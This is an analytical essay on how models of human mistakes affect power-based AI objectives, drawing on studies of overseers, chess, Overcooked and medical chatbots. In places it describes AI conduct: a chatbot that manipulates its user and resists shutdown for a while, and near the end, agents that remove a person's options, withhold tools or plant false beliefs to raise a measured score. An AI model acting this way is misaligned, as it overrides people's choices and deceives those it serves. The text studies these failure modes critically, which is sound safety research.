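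An overseer needs more than understanding to be effective. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, which fits real overseers better than requiring them never to miss anything.

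Weaker conditions require less of the person but also protect them less. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition that lets an AI resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later. Carey and Everitt consider an AI that decides for itself when it should stop. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, which in the example makes it shut down whenever it should. But a user who just wants the chatbot to obey would get −1 from it, compared with 0 from shutdown.

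Much of the theorem's strictness comes from allowing harms of any size. If every goal has a score between 0 and 1, as a chance of success does, one lapse can lower the score by at most 1. An obedient AI whose overseer lapses 1% of the time then leaves the person at most 0.01 worse off, on average, than if the AI were shut down. A designer who can limit the possible harm this way could rely on an imperfect overseer, but would still need to estimate how often that overseer makes mistakes.

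## Mathematical models of a person who makes mistakes

To estimate how often a person will make mistakes, a designer first needs a rule for how those mistakes happen. A small task shows how much the common rules differ. A hospital visitor chooses one of four corridors at each of three junctions and can't turn back. Each of the 64 possible routes leads to a different ward. To reach a particular ward, the visitor has to choose the right corridor all three times.

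| Visitor | Chance of reaching the ward | Power in bits | Chance with a sign at the first junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 6.00 | 1 |
| Takes a wrong turn 10% of the time | 0.73 | 5.09 | 0.81 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 3 | 0.53 | 4.15 | 0.71 |
| Plans two junctions ahead | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0.016 | −6.00 | 0.063 |

The power column shows the result of the bit formula for these 64 goals only, with ζ = 2 and no discount. For the last column, someone puts up a sign at the first junction that lists the wards along each corridor, and the visitor always follows it.

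The choice of model affects the estimated benefit of help as well as the estimate of power. The sign adds 4 bits for the visitor who plans two junctions ahead, but only 0.9 for the Boltzmann-rational visitor and 0.3 for the one with a fixed error rate. If the same sign were placed at the third junction, it would help the last two visitors as much as before but wouldn't help the planner at all. An assistant that has only one sign and uses the wrong model could therefore put it where it doesn't help the visitor.

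### Fixed error rates and Boltzmann choice

A fixed error rate describes lapses of attention. With a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of three junctions, the visitor succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. The modeller needs only one number, but it is the same at a well-signed junction as at one where all four corridors look alike.

A Boltzmann-rational visitor makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice. To find their chance of success, the modeller starts at the last junction, where the right corridor has value 1 and the other three have value 0. With β at 3, the chance of choosing correctly there is

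e^3 / (e^3 + 3) = 0.870

At the second junction, the right corridor is worth only 0.870, because the visitor may still go wrong at the third. The same rule now gives

chance of the right corridor = e^(3 × 0.870) / (e^(3 × 0.870) + 3) = 0.819

value = 0.819 × 0.870 = 0.713

At the first junction, the right corridor is worth 0.713. The visitor chooses it with probability 0.739, so their chance of reaching the ward is 0.739 × 0.713 = 0.527.

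This visitor is least reliable at the first junction, because they expect to make mistakes later and so have less to gain from a correct first choice. An overconfident visitor who expected to make no mistakes later would do better in this model, choosing correctly 87% of the time at every junction and reaching the ward 66% of the time.

The effect is hard to believe on longer routes. With six junctions, the Boltzmann-rational visitor takes the right corridor at the first junction only 35% of the time, barely better than chance, and reaches the ward 5% of the time. The visitor with a fixed error rate reaches it 53% of the time. People who know a route don't usually choose almost at random at the first turn just because five more follow.

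The link between stakes and errors is plausible for many everyday choices, since people take more care when they have more to lose. If the right corridor at the last junction were worth 2 instead of 1, the predicted error rate there would fall from 13% to 0.7%. But people can also make more mistakes under pressure. A visitor rushing to see a dying relative may take more wrong turns than one looking for the gift shop. In a power measure that scores every goal from 0 to 1, the rule can't represent either effect unless the modeller gives each goal its own β.

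The error rate for a given β also depends on the number of options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests values between about 3 and 7 for people who err between 5% and 0.1% of the time. That conversion works for a choice between two options. With four corridors, a β of 3 gives an error rate of 13%, because each wrong corridor gets its own share of the probability. If the hospital divided one wrong corridor into two lanes and the modeller counted them separately, the error rate would rise to 17%.

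The most serious weakness of both rules is that they treat mistakes as independent, which also limited the confirmation result. A Boltzmann-rational visitor who comes on five separate days has a 98% chance of reaching the ward at least once, but a visitor who has misremembered the route may fail on all five. The 2025 paper mentions an optional extension that adds a bias to each action, which could represent a previous inclination or social pressure. A bias towards one wrong corridor would make the same mistake likely on every visit, but the modeller would have to know which corridor the bias favours.

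### Planning that stops short of the goal

The visitor who plans two junctions ahead makes no slips. At the first junction, they follow each corridor in their head as far as the third junction, see no ward, and pick one of the four corridors at random. If they choose correctly, they can see the wards from the second junction onwards and make no further mistakes. Their chance of success is therefore 1 in 4.

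Unlike a Boltzmann rule, this model represents how hard it is to work out what to do. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent in two mazes. In the first, the agent can easily find a route to either an orange star or a blue one, and it prefers the orange star. In the second, the route to the orange star is harder to find, so the agent goes to the blue star, although the best route to the orange star is no longer than in the first maze. A Boltzmann rule depends only on the true value of each action, so it predicts the same behaviour in both mazes.

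Jacob and colleagues replace β with a budget, the number of steps of computation that an agent performs before it acts. They estimate both the budget and what the agent wants from its behaviour. Running a separate calculation for every possible budget would be slow, so they use methods that can stop at any point and still return an answer. One long run then also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

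They tested the idea on five programs that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The budget model predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead. The Boltzmann model also estimated about the same β for all five programs, despite their very different abilities. However, the programs followed the budget model by design, so the test shows that the method can find planning limits where they exist but doesn't show that people have them.

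The programs also estimate the value of the furthest positions their planning reaches, using the reward at each exit and its distance. This is more sensible than guessing, but the distance ignores walls, so a program can head for an exit it cannot reach from there. A hospital visitor might likewise choose the corridor that points towards their ward. If that corridor bends away, they will make the same mistake every time and never arrive, whereas a visitor who guessed would succeed a quarter of the time.

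Planning depth therefore explains some repeated errors that independent slips cannot, but it doesn't explain why people slip when they know the way, or why a porter who has walked the route many times doesn't need to plan.

### False beliefs

Suppose a visitor confuses two corridors at the second of three junctions but knows the other two junctions well. If the visitor otherwise chooses optimally, they are certain they will reach the ward but always fail to reach it.

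If the visitor is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 3, they expect to succeed 53% of the time. But they take the right corridor at the second junction only when they fail to follow their plan, which happens about 6% of the time. If they then recognise where they are, their chance of reaching the ward is about 4%. With a β of 5, they expect to succeed 94% of the time, but their actual chance is 0.7%. A higher β lowers this visitor's chance of success because they follow the wrong plan more reliably.

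A power measure has to distinguish these two values. The value a person expects determines what they do, so the modeller needs it to construct pol, but power has to be based on the value they would actually obtain, because that determines what they can achieve.

False beliefs are harder to model than slips because a single number can't describe a false belief. The modeller has to specify what the person believes and whether they learn from failure. For example, most people who failed to find a place once would then ask for directions.

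### Heitzig and Potham's model of a person

The 2025 paper combines several of these ideas. Its model first works out how good each action seems to the person, given their goal:

apparent value = the worst result the robot could still cause, averaged over what the person believes other people will do

It then mixes habit with deliberate choice:

chance of an action = ν × its chance under habit + (1 − ν) × its chance under the Boltzmann rule

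where ν is the share of choices made by habit, and the Boltzmann rule uses the apparent values.

Each person's beliefs about other people are fixed inputs to the model. A driver might expect everyone else to keep to the right because that is the local norm, without calculating what would be best for each of them. Fixing beliefs this way is more realistic than assuming that everyone predicts everyone else correctly, and it means the modeller does not have to choose among several equilibria. The beliefs can differ from one situation to another, but the model has no rule for how people revise them.

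The assumption about the robot is much less realistic. The person expects the robot to take whichever action is worst for the person's own goal, out of all the actions it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not for realism. It also lets them work out the person's behaviour before they know the robot's policy.

The drawback is that the modelled person can give up for no good reason. Suppose a robot porter could lock any ward as the visitor arrives, but never would. The worst result is then the same for every route, so the modelled visitor chooses at random and has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the ward. If the porter promises to leave the doors alone, the chance rises to 53% (with β at 3 and no habits), and the visitor's power increases by about 10 bits. A real visitor would probably have walked to the ward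 anyway, so the promise would have made little difference.

Habit can raise or lower the visitor's chance of reaching the ward. Suppose they take the leftmost corridor out of habit 20% of the time and otherwise follow the Boltzmann rule with a β of 3. They reach the ward 63% of the time if the leftmost corridor is right at all three junctions, and 44% of the time if it is wrong only at the second. The model allows for repeated errors because the habit always favours the same corridor. But each step is independently habitual or deliberate, so the model doesn't describe someone who walks the whole way without thinking, unless the modeller adds the person's state of mind to the description of the world.

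The 2025 paper calculates both the value a person expects and the value they would obtain, but uses only the second to measure power. Expectations can be too low as well as too high. In one of the paper's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Someone who cooperates succeeds with probability 3/4 if the other does too, and 1/3 otherwise. Someone who doesn't cooperate succeeds for certain if the other does, and with probability 1/6 otherwise. If each believes the other won't cooperate, cooperating looks better to both, so they both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4 rather than the 1/3 they expected.

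| Case | Chance the person expects | Chance they actually have |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor who has confused two corridors, β = 3 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Visitor who fears that the porter will lock the ward | 0 | 0.016 |
| Two people who each wrongly expect the other not to cooperate | 0.33 | 0.75 |

In the main equations, people can see the full state of the world, as in the standard treatment of the optimal human at the keypad. The supplement gives an alternative version in which each person acts only on what they remember seeing.

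A further difficulty is that the equations can have several solutions when a person can return to the same situation. In the 2025 paper's example, someone can stay in a good place and receive a reward of 1 at every step, or leave it for ever. Staying is worth more to a person who expects to keep staying, so that expectation makes them more likely to stay, while a person who doubts they will stay is more likely to leave. With a β of 0.275 and a discount factor of 0.99, there are solutions in which the person stays 73%, 85% or almost 100% of the time at each step. (The paper prints lower figures, beginning at 52%, but the immediate reward alone makes the person stay at least 57% of the time.) The modeller then has to choose between very different people with the same β. This can't happen in the hospital example, because nobody there can return to an earlier situation.

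### The locked-door experiment

The 2025 paper tests its method in one small simulation. A person stands on a grid behind a locked door that they can't open. A robot knows that the person might want to reach any open cell, but not which one. It learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase the person's long-term power. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved aside so that the person could get through.

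The result shows that the learning method can find a sequence of several useful steps without being told the person's goal. It is only weak evidence about the human model, because opening the door is a good idea under almost any model. Suppose there are ten cells on each side of the door. Opening it takes an optimal human from log2 10 = 3.32 bits to log2 20 = 4.32 bits, a gain of exactly one bit. A person who reaches each accessible cell only half the time gains the same amount, going from 1.32 bits to 2.32 bits.

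Most of the human model also went unused. With only one person on the grid, beliefs about other people played no role. During training, the share of the simulated person's choices made at random gradually fell to about 10%, and extra rewards for moving closer to the goal helped them learn efficient routes. The paper gives no values for β or ν and doesn't repeat the experiment with a different kind of person. The five runs test whether the robot learns reliably, but not whether its behaviour depends on the kind of person it assumes.

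A more revealing experiment would give the robot a choice on which the models disagree. For example, the robot might have one key that can open only one of two doors, with the person starting in a room of ten cells. The first door leads to 20 cells at the end of a winding passage, and the second leads to five cells nearby. If the person reaches nearby cells 90% of the time but distant ones only 10%, they have 3.05 bits of power with the first door open and 3.60 with the second. A robot that assumed the person acts optimally would open the first door, because it leads to more cells.

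### Axioms for power and an outside model of behaviour

In the August 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham reverse the order of work by taking the person's policy for each goal as given and then asking what form a measure of power should have. They begin with six conditions on a person's capability for one goal. Among other things, capability must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, below 1 until the goal is attained, and 1 once it is. It must also depend only on the probability of each capability level at the next step.

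Heitzig and Potham prove from these conditions that the next step's capability enters the formula through an average, possibly after an increasing transformation. The conditions don't determine which transformation. They choose the simplest option, the discounted average in their capability figure C, and call this a pragmatic choice.

Seven more conditions determine how to combine the capabilities for different goals:

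| Condition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability, every increase counts, a goal with equal capability in two situations doesn't affect their ranking, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term grows faster than the capability itself |
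| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher | Each term is the capability raised to a fixed power ζ, which is above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

Someone who can choose any of four outcomes in the kitchen and any of four in the garden can bring about any of 16 combinations. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives 4 bits, 2 for the kitchen plus 2 for the garden.

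Some of these conditions are debatable. The condition in the first row treats every goal alike, so reaching the emergency ward counts no more than reaching the gift shop. The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the goals. If the modeller listed ten shelves in the gift shop as separate goals, the shop would count ten times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest making each possible state of the world its own goal. But the 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea, partly because such goals cause problems when someone makes the world model more detailed.

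None of the conditions concerns how skilled the person is. The formula can be applied to every visitor in the hospital table to turn their chances of success into bits, but it doesn't help anyone decide which visitor is realistic. The earlier results on menus and confirmations therefore depend on the Boltzmann and fixed-error rules that Heitzig and Potham add for those examples. The 2025 model remains in an appendix as one possible choice, with its fixed beliefs, habits and Boltzmann rule, but without the rule that people expect the worst from the robot.

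This division lets a designer replace the model of behaviour, possibly with one learned from data, without deriving the measure again. It also removes the problem of several self-confirming answers from the power calculation, because each goal has a single value once the policies of the person and the robot are fixed. The problem can still arise when someone constructs the person's policy.

The result now depends heavily on whatever supplies that policy. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. In the hospital example, changing the assumed β from 3 to 5 raises the visitor's calculated power from 4.15 to 5.81 bits, although neither the corridors nor the visitor has changed. The formula satisfies every axiom with either value of β.

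## Human models learned from behaviour and experiments

A designer can estimate β from records of what people do. Suppose 100 visitors to the hospital reach the last junction and 87 of them take the right corridor for their ward. With four corridors, the Boltzmann rule fits this share exactly when

β = ln(3 × 0.87 / 0.13) = 3.0

With only 100 visitors, any β between about 2.5 and 3.8 would fit reasonably well. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes learning a separate β for each state, so that the modelled visitor can be less reliable at a confusing junction than at a well-signed one.

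Behaviour cloning replaces the formula with a neural network. The modeller collects pairs of situations and actions, then trains the network to give the recorded actions as much probability as possible. The modeller doesn't have to explain why people make mistakes. If most lost visitors take the same wrong corridor, the network learns that pattern, whereas the Boltzmann rule spreads their errors evenly over all three wrong corridors. Behaviour cloning needs a large amount of data, and the network may predict badly in situations missing from that data.

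### Partners in a virtual kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a cloned human model helps an AI work with people. They chose Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and serve soup together, because wrongly assuming that the other player is optimal does more harm in cooperation than in competition. In one small example, an AI that assumes a perfect opponent would score 3 points if that were true, and scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, it would score 8 points with a perfect partner, but scores 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

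They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model was the training partner for an AI, and the other took the place of a person in the tests. Other AIs trained with copies of themselves or with a small population of AIs, so they learned to play with partners much like themselves. They scored very well with such partners, but when paired with the test model they did far worse than the AI that had trained with a human model.

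Sixty people then played, each with one type of AI. The AI trained with the human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people adapted during the game, which the cloned model does not do. In one kitchen, the self-trained AI kept to a single delivery route even when a player was blocking it, and players learned to step aside.

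The cloned models also sometimes repeated the same useless action indefinitely, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same position. The models predicted people very poorly in two of the kitchens. A planning program that relied on one cloned model also got stuck in loops when it was paired with the other, although it did well when it had the exact model of its partner.

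Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, wanted to capture the repeated mistakes that the Boltzmann rule misses, without needing recordings of the task. In their model, a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps it:

chance of a policy ∝ e^(β × the policy's expected score)

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day. The new model uses the four days as evidence of which policy the person has, starting from an assumption about how consistent people are. With their setting for this assumption, and if we ignore differences in length, a person who took one of three routes on all four days would take it again with probability 4.2/4.6, or 91%.

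The Boltzmann rule and a self-trained AI predicted people's actions no better than random guessing on Carroll's recordings from three kitchens. The new model, given less than three minutes of play, did nearly as well as a cloned one. Part of the difference comes from players standing still, which accounted for most of the recorded actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those out, the Boltzmann rule did better, but still worse than the new and cloned models. AIs trained with the new model also cooperated better than those trained with the Boltzmann rule, but Laidlaw and Dragan tested this only with a cloned model in place of a person.

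Unlike a cloned model, the policy distribution accepts any goal and returns the policies a person might follow to achieve it, so it could serve as pol. The Overcooked experiments tested the model's predictions for only one goal, serving soup.

Carroll and colleagues could not rule out that a clumsy training partner helps an AI by exposing it to more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Several later methods rely on varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) generates many partners from a model that can learn from either artificial players or people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses artificial partners that play badly in different ways, and reports that the resulting AIs coordinated well with 40 real players. But an AI can cooperate with many kinds of partner without being able to predict any particular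 person, so this success doesn't provide a human model for measuring power.

### Chess players at different levels

Online chess supplies far more data than a kitchen experiment. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on games between players in one rating band. Each network was best at predicting the moves of players rated in or near its training band.

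The study also tried to imitate weaker players by limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could search. Of 15 such versions, the stronger ones were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players. Limiting the search makes the engine play worse, but its mistakes are not the ones that weak players make. Limiting an optimal planner may therefore be a poor way to model a real person.

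*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from games played in 2022:

| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
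| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, a larger chess model that also searches ahead | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. If a player chooses evenly between two moves, the best possible accuracy is 50%. A model that gives each move a probability of one half would still be ideal for calculating that player's chance of winning, so correct probabilities matter more for measuring power than correct guesses.

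The models can also miss circumstances that change how well people play. Maia-3's training data leave out positions after a player has dropped below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models on games that included time trouble, but let only one of them see the clock. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, they found these rates of serious mistakes:

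| Player or model | Rate of serious mistakes |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Model that sees the clock | 11.4% |
| Same model, told there is plenty of time | 9.0% |
| Model that does not see the clock | 9.5% |

Every row used the same board positions, so they can't explain the difference. However, these figures come from one training run per model. A larger model that saw the clock beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points on games from May 2026, and by almost 5 points when time had nearly run out. *Otter* (2026), which uses the clock and earlier moves, reports 55.23% accuracy against the 53.25% published for Maia-2. A model that ignores time pressure would overestimate the power of people in a hurry.

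Modelling a particular player is harder. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting an early Maia network to an individual took at least 5,000 of that player's games and improved accuracy by four or five points. A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games.

All these models learned from people who were presumably trying to win. None of them can predict what a player would do if they wanted to lose in ten moves, or to keep their queen no matter what.

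### Language models that imitate people

A language model can at least read a description of a new goal. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data came from 160 experiments rewritten as text, including the instructions and what each participant did.

One of these, the two-step task, measures how much people plan. A first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may earn a reward. Some people work out which first choice leads where, while others repeat whatever earned a reward last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) on this task was 0.51. This means it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. When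 Centaur generated its own choices, its mix of planners and repeaters was much like the human one, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but doubt that it models thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur only continues a story about someone taking part in the experiments, rather than taking part itself. A designer who wants to predict more choices in a familiar experiment can ignore this dispute. But to use Centaur as pol, the designer would have to trust its predictions for goals and situations unlike any it learned from, and there is less reason to trust them if Centaur does not model the mechanism behind the behaviour.

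Developers also use language models to play the user when they test AI agents. In a popular test called τ-bench, a simulated customer asks for help, and the agent has to solve the problem within a company's rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and cooperated more than the people did. They gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *UserProxyBench* (2026) includes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was supposed to test.

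*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the language model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

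These errors matter less for some uses. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. Measuring power requires success rates as well as rankings. If the simulated person volunteers everything the assistant needs, the estimate leaves out the benefit of the assistant asking good questions.

### One record, several possible people

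Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine pol. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a goal and a planner. The planner is a function that takes a goal and returns a policy, which is exactly what pol does. An observer who knows the person's policy perfectly learns only that

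planner(goal) = observed policy

Their first theorem is that, for any observed policy and any goal, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is to choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever the goal is.

Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want. A power measure doesn't need to know that, but it does need the planner, and the equation leaves the planner open too. Suppose the resident of the lobby goes to the garden every morning without exception. At least three explanations fit:

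| Explanation | Where they would go if they wanted the garden | Where they would go if they wanted the street | Power over the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want the garden and choose perfectly | Garden | Street | 1 bit |
| They go to the garden whatever they want | Garden | Garden | 0 bits |
| They want the street and always choose wrongly | Street | Garden | None, since they fail at both |

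Observing the resident on more mornings wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour. Knowing that the resident wants the garden would rule out the third, but the first two would still predict different things if the resident wanted the street.

The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can be wrong about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the observed policy. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to add that the person would act this way whatever they wanted, or that everything they did was exactly what they wanted, so that someone who burns the onions wanted them burnt. These explanations are therefore among the shortest possible, at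 least in any reasonable programming language.

A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must separate mistakes from intentions. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

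Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions that can't be derived from the behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they include judgements about what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption in the Boltzmann rule is that a β estimated from one goal applies to every other goal. This may be reasonable for finding two different wards in the same hospital, but much less so for finding a ward and repairing a watch.

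### Giving people a goal

An experimenter can learn more about pol by choosing the goal. They could offer the resident a reward for reaching the street one morning and the garden the next. A resident who chooses perfectly would reach both, one who acts from habit would reach only the garden, and one who always chooses wrongly would reach neither.

The same method can estimate attainable utility directly. The experimenter lists a set of goals, then randomly assigns each participant one goal and either access to the AI or no access. The share of participants who achieve a goal with the AI estimates its attainable utility when the AI is on, and the share who achieve it without the AI is the baseline. The experimenter doesn't need a formula for human error, because the results already include the participants' mistakes.

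The method assumes that participants adopt the goal. In Carroll's study, some people seemed more interested in testing the AI than in making soup, and got in its way on purpose. The researchers removed 41 recordings of uncooperative or broken play. With all the recordings included, the advantage over the self-trained AI was no longer significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01).

An average over many participants can also hide how much power each one has. Suppose half of them succeed at each of two goals. This could be because half the people can achieve both goals and the rest neither, or because everyone can achieve exactly one. In the first case, half the people have 1 bit of power and the others have none, while in the second everyone has 0 bits, the amount for someone who is certain to achieve one goal and can't achieve the other. Testing each person on both goals would distinguish the cases,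 although practice on the first might change how they do on the second.

### People using language models for medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. The trial used ten scenarios and randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, any source they liked.

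On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most about 35% of cases, no better than the control group. When deciding what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance, the models alone were right about 56% of the time, and people using them were right less than 45% of the time.

An optimal human would give the model the complete scenario and repeat its answer. If we count the ten scenarios as ten goals, a success rate of 95% on each would give 3.17 bits of power, while 35% gives 0.29. An estimate based on the models' own scores would therefore have overstated people's power by almost three bits. The comparison with the control group suggests that access to a model did little or nothing to help people identify the condition.

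The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had not predicted the problem, which fits the finding that simulated users are unusually forthcoming.

The trial shows that a model's score alone can be a very poor estimate of what people achieve with it. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the trial doesn't show how people would do with the systems available in late 2026.

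### Goals and people that trials miss

Trials become too large if they have to cover many goals. Suppose people achieve a goal half the time without an AI, and an inspector wants to know whether the AI breaks Turner's 98% margin. The inspector then has to tell a success rate of 50% from one of 49%. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 39,000 people in each group. Checking 100 such goals separately would take nearly eight million participants.

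Researchers also have to think of each goal before they can assign it. They are unlikely to include what a person would want after a rare accident, and they can't ethically ask participants to pursue some of the goals that matter most for safety, such as harming someone. A fitted model can predict behaviour for goals that fall between those in a trial, but only by assuming that people pursue similar goals in similar ways.

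Long-term goals are difficult to study for a different reason. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with six types of AI, and the typical participant finished in 34 minutes. Turner suggested that non-obstruction should consider a period of about a year, and learning the piano sonata in the earlier example takes three years. Few people would practise every day for three years because an experimenter asked them to, so assigning people a goal probably can't show how persistently they would pursue their own.

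People also change during a trial. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that pairs of people improved from one Overcooked episode to the next as they worked out shared strategies. An average over those episodes is too low for experienced pairs and too high for new ones. Someone who uses a medical chatbot for a year may learn which symptoms to mention, or may stop looking things up elsewhere and forget how. A model cloned from their first week of use would keep making mistakes they had learned to avoid and would still have skills they had lost.

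## Incentives that a realistic human model creates

If a model of a person includes mistakes the person has since learned to avoid, it underestimates their ability. An agent that uses this model can take away options the person would have used well and record no loss of power.

The extreme case is a β of 0. This person presses one of k buttons at random, so each outcome has a 1 in k chance, and the menu formula reduces to

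power = log2 k − ζ log2 k = (1 − ζ) log2 k

Because ζ is above 1, the result is zero for a single button and negative for any larger number. With ζ at 2, a panel of 19 buttons counts as −4.25 bits. An agent that removes 18 of them counts a gain of 4.25 bits, while a person whose β is really 3 loses all of their 2.40 bits. The formula doesn't even favour leaving the button the person uses most. (A single button also scores highest under Heitzig and Potham's full measure.)

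The agent would do the same to people it considers merely unreliable. With ζ at 2, it leaves a person only one button if it expects them to choose correctly between two less than about 71% of the time. With ζ at 3, the threshold rises to 79%.

A plain average over goals would not change, because the random person achieves one goal in k on average with either panel. Non-obstruction would detect the loss, because the chance of each removed outcome falls from 1 in 19 to zero.

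### Reliability as something an agent can change

If β depends on the situation, the agent can also gain by raising it, for example through the lessons discussed earlier. The agent has the same incentive whether β rises because the person has learned something or because they have less to decide. The table uses invented values of β for a person who struggles with a panel of 19 buttons.

| What the agent does | Buttons | β | Chance of the right one | Power in bits |
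|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the panel alone | 19 | 2 | 29% | 0.69 |
| Gives a short lesson | 19 | 2.5 | 40% | 1.63 |
| Installs a simpler panel | 4 | 6 | 99% | 1.98 |
| Adds clear labels | 19 | 3 | 53% | 2.40 |
| Gives a long lesson | 19 | 4 | 75% | 3.43 |

Clear labels do better than the simpler panel here, so an agent that can add them has no reason to remove buttons. If it can't, it has to compare the simpler panel with the long lesson, which takes time. For one person, and with the parameters for inequality and risk aversion set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to keep this total small:

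2^(−power now) + γ × 2^(−power at the next step) + γ² × 2^(−power at the step after) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the robot prefers the lesson if it takes fewer than about 36 steps, but with a γ of 0.9 it does so only if the lesson takes at most three. If a robot looking after an elderly person discounts the future heavily, it might therefore keep them at home, where they rarely make mistakes, instead of helping them learn the bus routes.

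Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. A robot that relied on such an estimate could improve it by giving people less to think about.

### Withheld tools and false beliefs

A realistic model allows for accidents and false beliefs, which gives the robot new ways to raise measured power.

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, "without formal analysis", that their robot would give a person the means to harm themselves only if it believed they would most probably not do so. As with the coma pill, the acceptable risk can be very low. Suppose a car would raise someone's power from 5 bits to 5.5, but a crash would permanently reduce it to zero. With γ at 0.99, the robot provides the car only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,500 per step. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, a robot that overestimates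 the risk tenfold withholds the car.

They also conjecture that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when correct beliefs would make them less successful. The cooperation example in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests how. Two people with false beliefs about each other each succeed three times in four. With correct beliefs, they can't both settle on cooperating, because either would then do better by stopping. They might instead settle into a pattern where one always succeeds and the other succeeds a third of the time, or both might choose at random and succeed half the time.

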